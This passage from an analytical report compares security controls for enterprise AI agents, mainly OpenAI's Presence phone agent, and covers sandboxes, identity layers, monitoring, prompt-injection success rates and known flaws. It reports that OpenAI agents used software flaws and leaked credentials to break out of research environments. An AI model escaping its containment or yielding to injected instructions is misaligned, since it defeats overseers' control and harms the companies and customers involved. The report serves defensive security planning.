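*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* also covers OpenAI's own use of persistent agents, which keep working over long periods. It lists trusted control-plane services (software that manages agents from outside, for example by starting them and granting access), Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability, which means that staff can follow what the agents do. OpenAI evidently knows how to give an agent its own identity, but that doesn't show that a bank's Presence agent has one.

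OpenAI's developer toolkit separates an agent's controls from the place where its code runs. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* says this helps keep credentials away from code written by the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* says the design assumes attackers will try prompt injection and data theft. OpenAI has not said whether Presence uses this toolkit.

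Employees create ChatGPT Workspace Agents themselves, but administrators can suspend any agent, monitor every run and choose which tools and actions each group of users may have, according to Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation* (2026). Presence probably has a way to suspend agents too, because the control is so basic. If so, OpenAI could easily say who can use it and how fast it works.

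### Identity products from other companies

A company can also buy some of the missing controls separately, such as an identity layer, which is software that manages what each agent may access. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) presents this software as the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. Auth0 sells identity software, and its claim is too strong because an identity layer can't stop a caller from lying about a charge on their own account.

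Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform relies more on checks outside the running agent. It combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring and covers an agent's identity, authority and access, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). Such checks could help if an attacker took over the agent's own software.

A customer might be able to put either product between Presence and its own systems, depending on the integration. The customer has the most freedom on its own side of the connection, where it can, for example, require a short-lived token for every request to the billing system, whatever OpenAI uses internally.

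### Why support agents and coding agents need different controls

Coding agents are hard to contain because they need general abilities, such as running commands, editing files and installing software, and engineers cannot list every useful action in advance. Li and colleagues consider agents like OpenClaw insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, independent action, added extensions and privileged access in one loop. Sandboxes suit this problem because they let engineers limit what an agent can reach without having to predict what it will do.

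A billing agent needs only a few operations and has no reason to run code, so its company can write exact rules for each operation. But a sandbox would do little to prevent the agent's most likely failures, because a mistaken refund is an ordinary request to an approved system, and a disclosed invoice leaves through the conversation, which the company cannot block.

A coding agent usually works for someone who wants it to succeed and who suffers if it deletes the wrong file, whereas a phone agent answers strangers, and an attacker can hang up and try again. In tests that Anthropic cites, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results, the rate was 5% to 6%. Limiting failed or suspicious calls per account would therefore help a phone agent more than the single-attempt rate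 suggests.

Presence includes both an agent that talks to callers and Codex, so a customer needs to set exact rules for the first and run Codex in a sandbox that contains no customer credentials.

Coding and research agents can also look for ways around a boundary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used previously unknown software flaws and leaked credentials to break into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not involve Presence, but it is strong evidence that a model's understanding of its limits cannot replace access control.

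### Narrow deployments and hidden controls

Presence seems to compare well with self-service products because specialists scope and review each agent before launch. A self-service product lets many more people decide what an agent can access. If 500 employees each build an agent, the security team may have 500 sets of permissions to check.

Attackers can also target the tool used to build agents. In July 2026, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers could have used a single phishing link to create malicious agents. Nobody can create a Presence agent through the Workspace Agent Builder. Presence, the narrower product, can still be attacked, but it gives attackers fewer ways in and reviewers less to examine.

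One reason to be more sceptical of Presence is that outside researchers cannot inspect it as they can Anthropic's products. Anthropic learned from outsiders about the Cowork flaw that sent files to an attacker's account, and about three flaws that let a malicious project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust it. Researchers can run these products on their own computers, and Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. With Presence, they can call OpenAI's phone line and try to mislead the agent, but they cannot see which program checks a refund or what access the agent's credentials give.

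Customers can see more than the public, and OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish every detail of a bank's security. But outsiders have no basis for assuming that the undisclosed parts are better than Anthropic's were before those reports. How much credit a control deserves therefore depends on who can check it. The telephone company can itself verify that its billing system blocks access to a second customer's account, but it needs test results or an audit to check controls inside OpenAI's systems.

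Customers can easily test some of those controls themselves. During a staged call, an engineer could revoke the agent's token and then ask for another invoice. If the billing system still returns one, the customer has found a fault that a thief could exploit.
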